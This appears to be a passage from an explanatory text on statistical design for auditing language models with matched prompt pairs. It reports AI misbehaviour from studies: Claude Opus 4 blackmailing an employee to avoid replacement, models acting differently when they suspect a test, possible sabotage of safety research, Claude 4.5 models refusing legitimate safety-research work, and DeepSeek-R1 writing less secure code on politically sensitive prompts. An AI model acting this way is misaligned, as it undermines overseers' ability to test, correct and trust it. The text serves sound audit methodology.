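Kline and colleagues then asked which companies were discriminating. Of the 108, 31 had a p-value below 0.05 in a test for discrimination against Black applicants. Chance alone would produce only five or six, so most of the 31 were probably discriminating, but some were probably not. The false discovery rate is the expected share of such mistakes in a list. For a list of every company with a p-value up to p, it is

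false discovery rate = p × π₀ / (share of companies on the list)

where π₀ is the share of all companies that do not discriminate.

The large p-values give an upper limit on π₀, the share of companies that do not discriminate. Those companies have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while companies that discriminate have mostly small ones. If no company discriminated, about 48.6 of the 108 should have p-values above 0.55. The published estimate implies that only 19 had p-values that high, so π₀ is at most 19 / 48.6, or 39%.

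Twenty-three companies have p-values of 0.0257 or less. The false discovery rate for this list is at most 0.0257 × 0.39 / (23/108), or about 4.7%, so we should expect at most about one of the 23 to be a mistake. The evidence is about each company as a whole, not each of its jobs. Kline and colleagues could show only that there was discrimination in at least 20% of the jobs at these 23 companies.

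They did not name the companies in that study. In a follow-up, *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) sorted 97 of the companies into grades. Their rule required at least 80% confidence to rank one company as more biased than another. With industry information included, this gave four grades and put an expected 5% of pairs in the wrong order. The version they released the next year (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) named the companies.

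### Two models with the same average gap

In a prompt audit, the prompt takes the place of the employer. The table compares two invented models that both refuse 5 percentage points more often when the user claims to be a defense lawyer.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate without the cue | 10% on every prompt | 10% on every prompt |
| Refusal rate with the cue | 15% on every prompt | 60% on a tenth of prompts, 10% on the rest |
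| Average gap | 5 points | 5 points |
| Flips when each version runs once | 22% | 22% |
| Prompts the model refuses in both of two runs with the cue | 2.3% | 4.5% |

Lawyers who use model A get slightly worse service on everything. Lawyers who use model B are unaffected on most questions but can hardly get an answer on some subjects. The remedies differ, since the developer of model B should look for what the affected prompts have in common.

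An auditor who runs each version once can't tell these models apart, however many prompts the audit includes, because the number and direction of flips are the same. Two runs per version are enough to reveal a difference. In the corresponding case of employers, Kline and Walters proved that a study needs at least two applications from each group per job to measure how much discrimination varies.

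With more runs, the auditor can also better identify which prompts the cue affects. Suppose the auditor knows that the cue affects a tenth of model B's prompts, and picks a prompt that the model answered without the cue and refused with it. If the auditor ran each version once, the prompt is only 40% likely to be affected, because unaffected prompts are nine times as common and often change this way by chance. If the auditor ran each version twice, and the model answered both times without the cue and refused both times with it, the probability is 80%. With three runs of each version and the same consistent results, it is 96%.

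With 100 runs of each version, the auditor can estimate the effect on a single prompt without data from the others. The measured gap on one of model B's affected prompts would usually fall between 39 and 61 points. Model A's 5-point effect is much harder to detect on a single prompt because the margin of error would be about 9 points. An auditor would need almost 700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

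Repetition gives this information only if the temperature is above zero. An item-level effect also applies only to one model version, wording and group of settings. A company may replace the model behind a product name, and a new system prompt or temperature can change the refusal probabilities. Keita and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-4o-mini for their repeated prompts so the model could not change during the experiment. They had to leave GPT-3.5 out of a follow-up on what caused the salary gap in their results because OpenAI had retired it. Even a precise item-level effect supports only the single-prompt claim, not the property claim.

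### Opposite effects that cancel

An average near zero can hide large effects. Suppose "I'm a nurse" lowers the refusal rate by 20 points on each question about doses and raises it by 20 points on each question about taking medicines home from a hospital. If the audit has equal numbers of both, the average gap is zero, although the cue changes the refusal rate on every prompt.

Kline and colleagues found this pattern for gender. The companies contacted men and women equally often on average, but some favored men and others favored women. The standard deviation of the gender gap across companies was 2.7 points, larger than for race. Yet at a false discovery rate of 5%, the researchers could identify only one company that discriminated, a clothing retailer that did so against men. As many as 83% of the companies might have had no gender gap, so a small p-value was weaker evidence that any one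 company discriminated. An auditor can therefore be confident that effects vary across prompts without being able to identify which prompts show them.

An average effect in one direction can also hide effects in the other. Kline and Walters reanalyzed a study in which researchers sent eight applications to each of 802 jobs in Mexico City. The callback rate was 3 percentage points higher for women than for men. Employers discriminated against men in at least 19% of the jobs and against women in at least 9%.

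GPT-oss-120b might have shown effects of this kind in the hiring audit, since it had almost no racial gap but changed its answer in 12% of pairs. Gao and colleagues' data allow a partial test because each job posting had four pairs, with different names and work histories. If the model favored Black names for some jobs and White names for others, the flips for any one job would tend to go the same way. If their directions are unrelated, the job posting probably doesn't determine them.

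Auditors should decide how to group the prompts before looking at the results. Someone who sorts them by their results into "prompts where the cue helps" and "prompts where it hurts" will find both groups even if the differences are pure noise, which is another case of circular analysis. If one set of runs suggests a grouping, auditors should test it on new prompts.

### Fifty prompts are not 5,000 cases

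Suppose an auditor runs each of 50 prompts 100 times with the cue and 100 times without it. This produces 5,000 answers in each arm but tests the cue on only 50 requests. Treating repeated measurements of the same thing as independent cases is called pseudoreplication, a term from a 1984 article by the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert.

The standard error of the average gap shows why this matters:

standard error = √[(τ² + s²) / n]

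Here n is the number of prompts, τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across prompts, and s is the typical standard error of the measured gap on one prompt. More runs reduce s but not τ. For model B, τ is 15 points. The table shows the 95% margin of error around model B's 5-point gap for three audits that each collect 5,000 answers per arm.

| Design | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 prompts, 100 runs of each version | ±4.3 points |
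| 500 prompts, 10 runs of each version | ±1.8 points |
| 5,000 prompts, 1 run of each version | ±1.3 points |

An auditor who counted 50 prompts run 100 times each as 5,000 separate cases would report a margin of ±1.3 points instead of ±4.3. Running each prompt 1,000 times would narrow the true margin only to ±4.2. Adding prompts is therefore the better way to improve an estimate of the average, though more runs per prompt help more in identifying which prompts the cue affects.

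The smaller margin can be right if a company cares only about these 50 prompts, perhaps because they are the fixed questions in a product. In that case, the auditor's choice of prompts is not a source of error. The wording claim is about other questions of the same kind, so the larger margin applies to it.

Keita and colleagues discuss this problem in their study of matched résumés. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, 29,808 in all. They treated the candidate as the unit of analysis because the twelve versions share one work history. To test the overall salary gap between men and women, they averaged each candidate's gap over the six racial groups, so every candidate contributed one number.

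Keita and colleagues applied the same caution to agreement between groups. The male version got the higher average salary in all 60 combinations of model, recruiter persona and racial group. Because the same descriptions of men and women appeared in every racial group, the researchers say the six results for one model and persona are not independent replications. They base their claim of consistency on the ten combinations of model and persona. Those ten are not fully independent either, because every model read the same résumés with the same gendered descriptions.

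The simplest way to avoid pseudoreplication is to average within each prompt. Gao and colleagues used another method, the cluster bootstrap. They drew 6,006 job postings at random from their original 6,006, allowing repeats, and kept all four pairs each time they drew a posting. They then recalculated the gap, and repeated the whole process 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for GPT-3.5-turbo ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

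Treating all 24,024 pairs as independent gives the same interval to two decimal places. Clustering made no difference here because the racial gap apparently varied little from one posting to another. It would make a large difference for model B, and an auditor can't know in advance whether it will matter.

The prompt may also be too small a unit of analysis. If 50 prompts are made by filling in five templates, they provide only five independent tests of an effect that depends on the template. The auditor should cluster by whatever the prompts share, such as a template, a scenario or a source document.

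### Shrinking noisy estimates

An auditor who lists the prompts with the largest measured gaps will mostly overstate them, since prompts reach the top of such a list partly by luck. A hierarchical model corrects for this. It treats each prompt's true effect as one draw from a common distribution and the measured gap as that effect plus noise, and it estimates the distribution from all the prompts together. In its simplest form, the corrected estimate for one prompt is

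w × measured gap + (1 − w) × average gap, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

This correction is called shrinkage because it pulls noisy estimates toward the average. Suppose the average effect is 5 points, τ is 10, and a model given one prompt refuses in 4 of 20 runs without the cue and 10 of 20 with it. The measured gap is 30 points and its standard error is about 14, so w is 0.33 and the corrected estimate is 13 points. If the same rates came from 200 runs of each version, the corrected estimate would be 26 points.

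The formula works best when the effects follow a bell curve. Model B's effects are all either 0 or 50 points, so the formula would shrink the 50-point effects too much. Kline and colleagues used a more flexible method that estimates the shape of the distribution. It reduced the largest company gap from 9.5 points to 8.4, whereas the simple formula would have reduced it to between 5 and 6. It reduced a less certain gap from 7.9 points to 5.0.

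To test these corrected estimates, they calculated them from the first three rounds of the experiment and compared them with results from the last two. The estimates had a correlation of about 0.7 with the companies' underlying gaps in the later rounds. A prompt auditor can do the same by estimating effects from half the runs and checking them against the other half.

Even with shrinkage, an audit still needs to account for the number of tests. Keita and colleagues ran 555 salary comparisons for each recruiter persona and used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate. The procedure sorts m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × k / m, where k is its position in the list. That result and all before it count as significant. This is equivalent to setting π₀ to 1 in Kline and colleagues' formula, so the procedure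 is more conservative than theirs.

### CrowdStrike's audit of DeepSeek-R1

All these problems arise in an audit by the security company CrowdStrike, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The company tested whether DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, writes less secure code when a prompt mentions subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

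CrowdStrike started with the plain system prompt "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and added a type of client, such as "for a financial institution", a political or geographic phrase, such as "based in Tibet", or both. It tested 121 combinations, including the plain prompt, on 50 coding tasks with five runs each, for 30,250 answers per model. Another language model scored how vulnerable the code was. CrowdStrike ran the model itself rather than using DeepSeek's app, so the app's filters could not affect the answers.

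DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added words. When the system prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

#### How strong the headline result is

Fifty tasks with five runs each make 250 answers per combination. If both rates were calculated from 250 answers, they correspond to 68 vulnerable answers with the Tibet phrase and about 48 without it. A standard test that treats all the answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.03.

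That would be modest evidence if this were the only comparison. But CrowdStrike could compare 120 combinations with the plain prompt, and if none of the added words mattered, about four of those comparisons would still give a p-value this small. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the result would count as significant only if at least 82 of the 120 comparisons had p-values this small.

Clustering by task could make the evidence weaker or stronger. If the model switched from secure to vulnerable code in all five runs of four tasks, and nothing else changed, those four tasks would account for all 20 extra vulnerable answers. With only four changed tasks, the exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.125. If instead all the vulnerable code came from 20 difficult tasks, and the Tibet phrase made it somewhat more common on every one, the p-value would be about 0.003, because the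 other 30 tasks would add no noise. CrowdStrike would have to publish per-task results to show which case is closer to the truth.

The scoring adds some uncertainty. A person scored 85 randomly chosen answers, and the judge identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of them. This sample had fewer answers than combinations, so it can't show whether the judge was equally accurate on code for Tibet and code with no specified recipient.

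CrowdStrike also illustrates the effect with a single pair. DeepSeek-R1 wrote secure code for processing PayPal payments when given the plain prompt, but badly flawed code when the prompt said it was for a financial institution in Tibet. If the political phrases had no effect and the model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, about 15% of pairs would still, by chance, have a secure answer to the plain prompt and a vulnerable answer to the other. An audit of this size would contain hundreds of such pairs.

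#### The charge of cherry-picking

In the Lawfare newsletter *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) calls the finding genuinely concerning but suspects that CrowdStrike "might be cherry-picking particularly egregious results". He points out that CrowdStrike gave a rate for industrial control systems in Tibet but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other work in Tibet, and he assumes those rates were lower.

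CrowdStrike reports that several of the added phrases led to statistically significant differences, and that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs or the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong made code significantly less secure. It does not say how many phrases were significant, which test it used or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. At the 5% level, chance would produce about six significant results among 120, so chance alone could account for "several".

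It matters more which phrases were significant than how many. If nearly all of them mentioned subjects that are sensitive in China, chance would be a poor explanation, because false positives would also turn up among phrases about retailers and hospitals. CrowdStrike expected politically sensitive phrases to have an effect, so the natural test is to compare all of those phrases with all the harmless ones, averaging within each task. This single test would use thousands of answers and need no correction for 120 comparisons.

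The harmless phrases on CrowdStrike's list, such as a healthcare provider, a large retailer and "based in the USA", could also serve as placebos. If wording made no difference, the rates for these combinations would vary around their average with a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points. If they averaged 19% and varied no more than that, the Tibet result of 27.2% would be more than three standard deviations above their average, which is much stronger evidence than the comparison with a single plain arm. If they ranged from 12% to 27%, the Tibet result would be unremarkable.

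Some comparisons would also help identify the cause. "For an industrial control system based in the USA" is a better baseline for the headline prompt than the plain prompt is, because mentioning industrial control may itself change the code. CrowdStrike also tried "run by the Islamic State". If that phrase made the code just as insecure, the model might be reacting to any disreputable or controversial client, not to Chinese political sensitivities in particular. CrowdStrike lists enough phrases for 225 combinations but does not say which 121 it tested, so some of these comparisons may require new runs.

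Two further results support CrowdStrike's conclusion without settling it. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers showed similar and often larger effects, but the two models are too closely related for this to count as independent evidence. CrowdStrike also asked DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly for a website for Uyghurs, using several phrases that had already appeared to cause problems, and found severe flaws every time. A version for football fans had milder flaws. Repeating the test makes it less likely that the first result was due to chance, but CrowdStrike doesn't report the number of runs or how often the football version had flaws.

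#### Refusals to write code for Falun Gong

DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests for code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. This result is often cited beside the 27.2%, but it concerns a different phrase and a different outcome, and the evidence for it is much stronger. In 250 answers, 45% would be about 112 refusals. CrowdStrike doesn't state how often the model refused the same tasks with the plain prompt, but even if that rate were 10%, the difference would be too large for 120 comparisons or clustering by task to plausibly explain.

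The model's written reasoning also connects the refusals to the group. In some cases the model described Falun Gong as sensitive, planned the code in detail, and then answered with a one-line refusal. Written reasoning is not a reliable record of what causes an answer, but here it agrees with the comparison between models.

Refusals also make it harder to interpret how secure the remaining code is. Suppose a model writes vulnerable code for 19% of plain requests. With the Falun Gong phrase, it refuses 45%, writes vulnerable code for 14% and writes secure code for 41%. The share of requests that end in vulnerable code has fallen from 19% to 14%, but about 25% of the code the model writes is now vulnerable (14 / 55). The phrase could be making its code worse, or the model could be refusing more of the easy tasks. An auditor should report the shares of refusals, vulnerable code and secure code,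 and compare security task by task, using only tasks that the model completed in both arms.

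## From test prompts to ordinary use

Résumé audits were persuasive largely because researchers took care to hide the experiment from employers. The employers were real firms deciding whom to call about real jobs.

The applicants were invented, though, and Bertrand and Mullainathan conceded that their audit covered only the first stage of one route to a job. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) that researchers usually study decisions that depend entirely on written documents, such as an initial screening. Such an audit gives no information about interviews, pay or promotion.

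A prompt audit can test the same model that the public uses, but on requests that nobody needed answered. A cue's effect in ordinary use depends on how common each kind of request is, whereas an auditor who writes the prompts chooses those proportions. An auditor who tests the model without the product's system prompt, stored memories and tools may also get the effect on each kind of request wrong. Unlike employers in hiring audits, the model may detect that it is being tested.

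### Real applications and real conversations

Gaebler and colleagues replaced the invented applicants with real ones. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request, and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They changed names, pronouns and titles to make eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Eight language models rated the candidates from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the instructions, removed the interviews, or changed the district to a mostly White one in West Virginia.

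To keep the real documents consistent with the new names, the researchers removed mentions of a husband or wife and replaced each applicant's college with one of three Texas universities. They also devised the hiring procedure themselves, since the district did not, as far as they knew, use algorithms to assess candidates. The audit therefore combined nearly real documents with a guess about how an employer might use a model.

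Gaebler and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other tasks or other applicant groups. Some audits of names in hiring have found gaps in the opposite direction. The researchers also point out that a model can pass a name audit and still treat groups differently. If an employer's software deletes names and pronouns before the model reads the file, changing the name has no effect, but the rest of the file may still reveal the applicant's race or gender, for instance through dialect or a job that mostly women do. When the researchers stripped the original applications this way, a simple classifier could still predict race and gender quite accurately, and the differences in how often GPT-3.5 selected each group changed little.

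The same limit applies to refusals. Suppose a company's logs show that its model refuses 12% of lawyers' requests and 5% of everyone else's. An auditor reruns the lawyers' messages without the words that state their profession, and the rate falls to 9%. The stated profession therefore accounts for 3 points of the 7-point gap, and a matched-pair audit measures only those 3. Lawyers who use the service still experience the full gap, because the other 4 points come from what they ask about and how they write.

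OpenAI's study *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT treats users differently depending on their names. The researchers took 1.1 million distinct messages that ChatGPT subscribers had sent, changed the name on the user's profile, and generated new answers with six models. They used only the first message of each conversation, because a different first answer might have led the user to write a different second message.

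GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. The researchers did not tell it which answer had gone to which name. In an earlier version where they did, GPT-4o labeled nearly any difference harmful, which is strong evidence for hiding the cue from a judge. Because answers also vary by chance, the score subtracts the rate of reverse stereotypes, such as a man getting the answer a stereotype would assign to a woman.

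On a random sample of conversations, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. It was higher when users asked for a story, averaging more than 2% with GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the six models. An audit of story requests alone would therefore have greatly overstated the rate in ordinary use. But stories were the one task where the oldest model did badly, and the overall average doesn't show this.

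Eloundou and colleagues also measured how different ordinary messages are from the prompts in a typical fairness audit. They mixed 18,900 prompts from DiscrimEval, Anthropic's set of yes-or-no decisions about people, with 18,900 random ChatGPT messages. They then used a standard clustering program to sort the mixture into two groups by meaning, without any information about where each prompt came from. The groups matched the two sources for 99.7% of the prompts. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model's biases are the same on both kinds of prompt, though this result doesn't prove that they differ.

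Because the study changed only the names in real messages, it could not detect unequal treatment that depends on how different groups write or what they ask about. All the messages were in English, and the researchers could not tell how biased answers affected people.

### When one prompt looks more like a test

If simple software can separate test prompts from ordinary ones, a language model may be able to too. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort the results from a matched pair in two ways. The template may make both prompts look like tests, or the cue may make one look more like a test than the other.

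Suppose that when a model treats a request as real, it gives harmful help 40% of the time without a cue and 50% of the time with it. When it treats a request as a test, it gives harmful help 5% of the time, with or without the cue. If it never treats ordinary requests as tests, the cue raises its rate of harmful help in ordinary use by 10 percentage points. The table shows what an audit would find.

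| What looks like a test | Plain prompts taken as tests | Cue prompts taken as tests | Harmful help, plain | Harmful help, cue | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| The template | 80% | 80% | 12% | 14% | +2 points |
| Mainly the cue | 10% | 50% | 36.5% | 27.5% | −9 points |

In the second row, the model takes 20% of the plain prompts to be real and 80% to be tests, so its rate of harmful help is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5%, or 12%. Most of the effect has disappeared, even though the two prompts are properly matched. In the third row, the cue seems to make the model safer, although it makes the model more harmful in ordinary use.

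*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, contains a cue of the second kind. It reports tests of whether four models working as research assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety research. The research would change the model doing the work in some versions and a different model in others. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 was generally more suspicious of the scenario when it was the model to be changed. Which model would be changed did not affect how often models refused overall. If it had, the researchers could not have attributed the effect to self-preservation, because the versions also differed in how much they looked like tests.

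Whether such suspicion is an artifact depends on its cause. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as an implausible reply from a simulated tool, from suspicion caused by the task. An implausible reply is a flaw in the test, but a model might also suspect a test when a real researcher asks it to make another model less likely to report wrongdoing. If real requests with the cue look as much like tests as the auditor's do, the suspicion is part of the cue's effect in ordinary use, and the auditor should not try to remove it.

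### What gives a test away

Much of the research on evaluation awareness relies on probes. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt. If a probe can separate test prompts from ordinary ones, researchers often conclude that the model represents the difference. But test prompts also tend to differ in format, for example by offering four lettered answers.

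*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated format from context by varying them independently across four sets of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. The first contained questions from standard benchmarks, and the second contained ordinary requests to a chatbot. For the third, another model rewrote ordinary requests in the style of a benchmark, mostly as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The fourth contained opening lines from a dialogue test, which were not in benchmark format.

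One probe was trained only on the benchmark questions and the ordinary requests, as is usual in this research. Another was trained on all four sets, so that format no longer predicted the correct label. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Usual training | Training on all four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
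| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Dialogue test in free form | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The usual probe had learned to recognize the format. Rewriting ordinary requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on it, so style was not the cause. Devbunova retrained the probe and left the model unchanged, so these percentages describe the probes, not what the model believed.

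The second probe's success is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe was evaluated on prompts from the same sources as its training prompts. It may have learned to tell chatbot requests from lines of dialogue instead of recognizing a test. Neither probe classified any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench, two well-known sets of harmful requests, as a test. Yet Devbunova notes that an earlier study found that probes consistently flagged safety benchmarks.

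Probes can disagree this much because their results depend on the prompts researchers use to build them. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of describing ordinary use, then built a probe from each of the 36 combinations, keeping the tasks identical. Noël then measured how well each probe separated tests from ordinary use in four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. With the same test announcement, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 for one description of ordinary use and −0.82 for another.

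Four models is a small sample for a correlation, but each pair of descriptions gave similar results on separate halves of the test items, so the reversal is not just noise. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Adding test items would barely help, because the models respond differently to different descriptions, so Noël recommends using many descriptions instead. An auditor who uses a probe to check whether a cue makes prompts look like tests should therefore build several probes, and should not rely on any of them if the cue changes the prompts' format.

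Models' own explanations are another kind of evidence. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters whether prompts came from a test or from real use, and why. Format and artificial details, such as mock websites, made up more than 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters and about 60% of those given by models with about 12 billion. Most of the other reasons concerned the prompt's apparent purpose or recognition of a known benchmark.

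A stated reason may not be the real one, so Singh and Chaudhary also traced which words had the most influence in two versions of Phi-3. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the effect in the smaller version and about 45% in the larger one, which is consistent with larger models relying less on a few telltale features and more on the whole prompt. The evidence for this shift comes from only a few models, all much smaller than today's leading ones. If the shift continues as models grow, removing lettered answers and placeholder names will do little to disguise a test from a leading model.

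### Why stated belief does not make a matched pair

Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment is often cited as evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. The study is the source of the scenario in which a model can blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the employee in 55.1% of the runs where its output described the situation as real, compared with 6.5% of the runs where its output described it as a test.

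The prompt was the same in both groups, but this is not a true matched pair because the researchers did not assign the one thing that differed, the model's stated belief. The model produced that belief in its reasoning, and whatever led it to write "this is real" may also have led it to blackmail someone. Comparing patients who chose to take a drug with patients who chose not to has the same problem.

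An invented example shows how large a gap can arise without any effect of belief. Suppose that in half the runs, the model's reasoning starts by dwelling on the threat. It then says the situation is real 90% of the time and resorts to blackmail 60% of the time. In the other half, the reasoning starts cautiously, and these rates are 20% and 5%. Within each half, what the model says about the situation has no connection with what it does. Among all runs in which the model says the situation is real, the blackmail rate is

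(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 50%

Among the runs in which the model's output states that it is in a test, the same calculation gives 11%. The order of events can also mislead, because a model that is already likely to hold back may produce text that mentions a test as one more reason to do so.

A model's comments about being tested are also an imperfect measure of its ability to distinguish tests from real use. In the UK case study, the preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning, compared with 26.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet when the researchers asked directly, Opus was slightly better than Sonnet at telling tests from real use in some comparisons. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

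Discarding runs in which the model voices suspicion creates a similar problem. The software that Souly and colleagues used can rewind a conversation and try another approach when the model voices suspicion or refuses, so the final version of a conversation is not a random sample of the model's behavior. Souly and colleagues reported results for the final version, for any version and for the average of all versions, so readers can see how much this selection affects the results.

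### Changing the belief directly

To measure the effect of a model's awareness of being tested, an auditor has to intervene to change that awareness. One method is steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken its tendency to act as if it held a certain belief. According to Devbunova's summary, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to behave differently during tests, found a direction in its activations connected with that behavior, and suppressed the behavior by removing that direction. This shows that steering can work on a model deliberately trained to be sensitive to tests. A model that learned to recognize tests in ordinary training might represent them differently.

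Singh and Chaudhary combined steering with rewriting. They chose 200 prompts that their six models confidently classified as tests, had another model replace the phrases that seemed to give the tests away, and steered the six models away from classifying the prompts as tests. Rewriting alone changed an average of 48% of the classifications, steering alone changed 27%, and the combination changed about 70%. Steering worked better in the larger models.

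These figures measure how the models classified the prompts, not whether the models became more or less likely to refuse or cause harm. Choosing prompts that the models classified confidently also makes some reversals likely after any edit, because of regression to the mean. An ordinary paraphrase and a random steering direction would be suitable placebos.

A complete experiment would vary both the cue and the model's belief about whether it is being tested. The auditor would run both prompts in each pair while steering the model toward "test", toward "real use" and in a random direction, then compare the cue's effect across the three conditions. If the lawyer phrase raises refusals by 20 points in all three, awareness of being tested is unlikely to explain the effect. If the effect disappears when the model is steered toward "real use", the phrase probably worked by making the prompt look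 like a test.

Steering requires access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give outsiders. An auditor without that access can add a sentence to both prompts that makes the request sound more real or more like a test. But "This is a safety test" may also signal that someone is watching, and a claim that the request is real may itself seem suspicious.

### How much the setting changes a score

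A model may also behave differently depending on the software around it. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models from early 2026 on four safety benchmarks. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that break a task into several calls to a model. One scaffold let the model use simple tools, another had a second copy of the model criticize its answer, and the third divided each question into parts, answered them separately and combined the results. Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analyzed 60,112 of them.

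The first two scaffolds each lowered the overall rate of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points, but the one that divided questions lowered it by 7.3 points. Part of this larger drop came from a change of format, because the copies of the model that worked on the parts rarely saw the multiple-choice options. In a smaller experiment with five models, showing the copies these options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss in four models and none in the fifth.

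The overall figure doesn't show how widely the models differ. On questions that measure sycophancy, dividing the question lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the questions about AI serve as comparisons.

| Benchmark | Multiple-choice score | Open-ended score | Difference in points |
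|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences reflect changes in both the answers and the scoring. Two reasonable ways to measure sycophancy can differ by 20 points, but that gap doesn't establish that models are 20 points less sycophantic in open conversation.

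In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found similar instability in rankings. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters under up to 48 combinations of prompt template, sampling method, number of worked examples and scoring rule. On XSTest, the set of similarly worded safe and unsafe requests, each of the six possible rankings of the models appeared under at least one combination. On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 combinations reversed the majority ranking of one pair of models.

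A small change can cause these reversals when models have nearly equal scores. Some reversals also come from mixing scoring rules. When Li and colleagues looked only at combinations that scored TruthfulQA by the probabilities of the listed answers, the ranking never changed. They also ran nominally the same test of one model in three popular software packages and got scores about 22 points apart on two benchmarks, because the packages scored different things.

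Neither study tested a matched pair. In a matched-pair audit, both arms share the format, scaffold and scoring rule, so anything that shifts both arms equally doesn't change the gap between them. The gap changes only if the setting alters the cue's effect. Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions when the setting changed, which suggests, though only by analogy, that a change of setting could also affect the two arms differently.

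A setting can also hide a gap by pushing both arms' scores toward the same end of the scale. On the BBQ questions, the best and worst of the five models were 6.7 points apart in multiple-choice form but only 2.5 points apart in open-ended form, where every model scored at least 97.5%.

### Bringing the audit closer to use

The most direct remedy is to take base prompts from logs of real use. Eloundou and colleagues could use OpenAI's logs, while outside auditors can use public collections such as WildChat and LMSYS, although their users may not be typical. Adding a cue to someone else's message can create contradictions, such as "I'm a nurse" before a message that mentions a high school exam the next day. The auditor should remove the conflicting details from both arms, as Gaebler and colleagues did with spouses and colleges, or drop the message before seeing any answers.

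Logs are less useful for studying rare, serious misbehavior, because they seldom contain the situations that might provoke it. Souly and colleagues instead used logs to check their simulation. They summarized tasks from records of their own institute's work with Claude Code, a programming assistant, and ran those tasks in a simulated version of the software, modeled on the real program's tools and requests. They then showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which came from a test.

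The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. This is good evidence that the simulation did not reveal which transcripts were tests. However, a model that is wrong much more often than chance can still tell the transcripts apart, so an auditor should look for accuracy close to 50%, not just low accuracy. In the sabotage scenarios, the models could still identify the test despite the realistic environment, often because the situation was so sensitive.

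The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. They acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that it won't be caught, so good behavior in scenarios that models recognize as tests provides limited reassurance. Their evidence about refusals is better. The two Claude 4.5 models often refused to help with safety research in the scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice when the researchers asked for help with their own work. Two incidents are too few to establish a rate, but they show that refusals also happened outside the tests.

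An auditor can apply the same check to a matched pair by showing a model both prompts, in random order, and asking which is more likely to come from a test. If the model picks the lawyer's version 90% of the time, the cue has changed how much the prompt looks like a test, as well as the user's profession. A rate near 50% suggests that the two prompts look about equally like tests, but both could still look more like tests than ordinary messages do. To check for that, the auditor has to compare each prompt with a real message.

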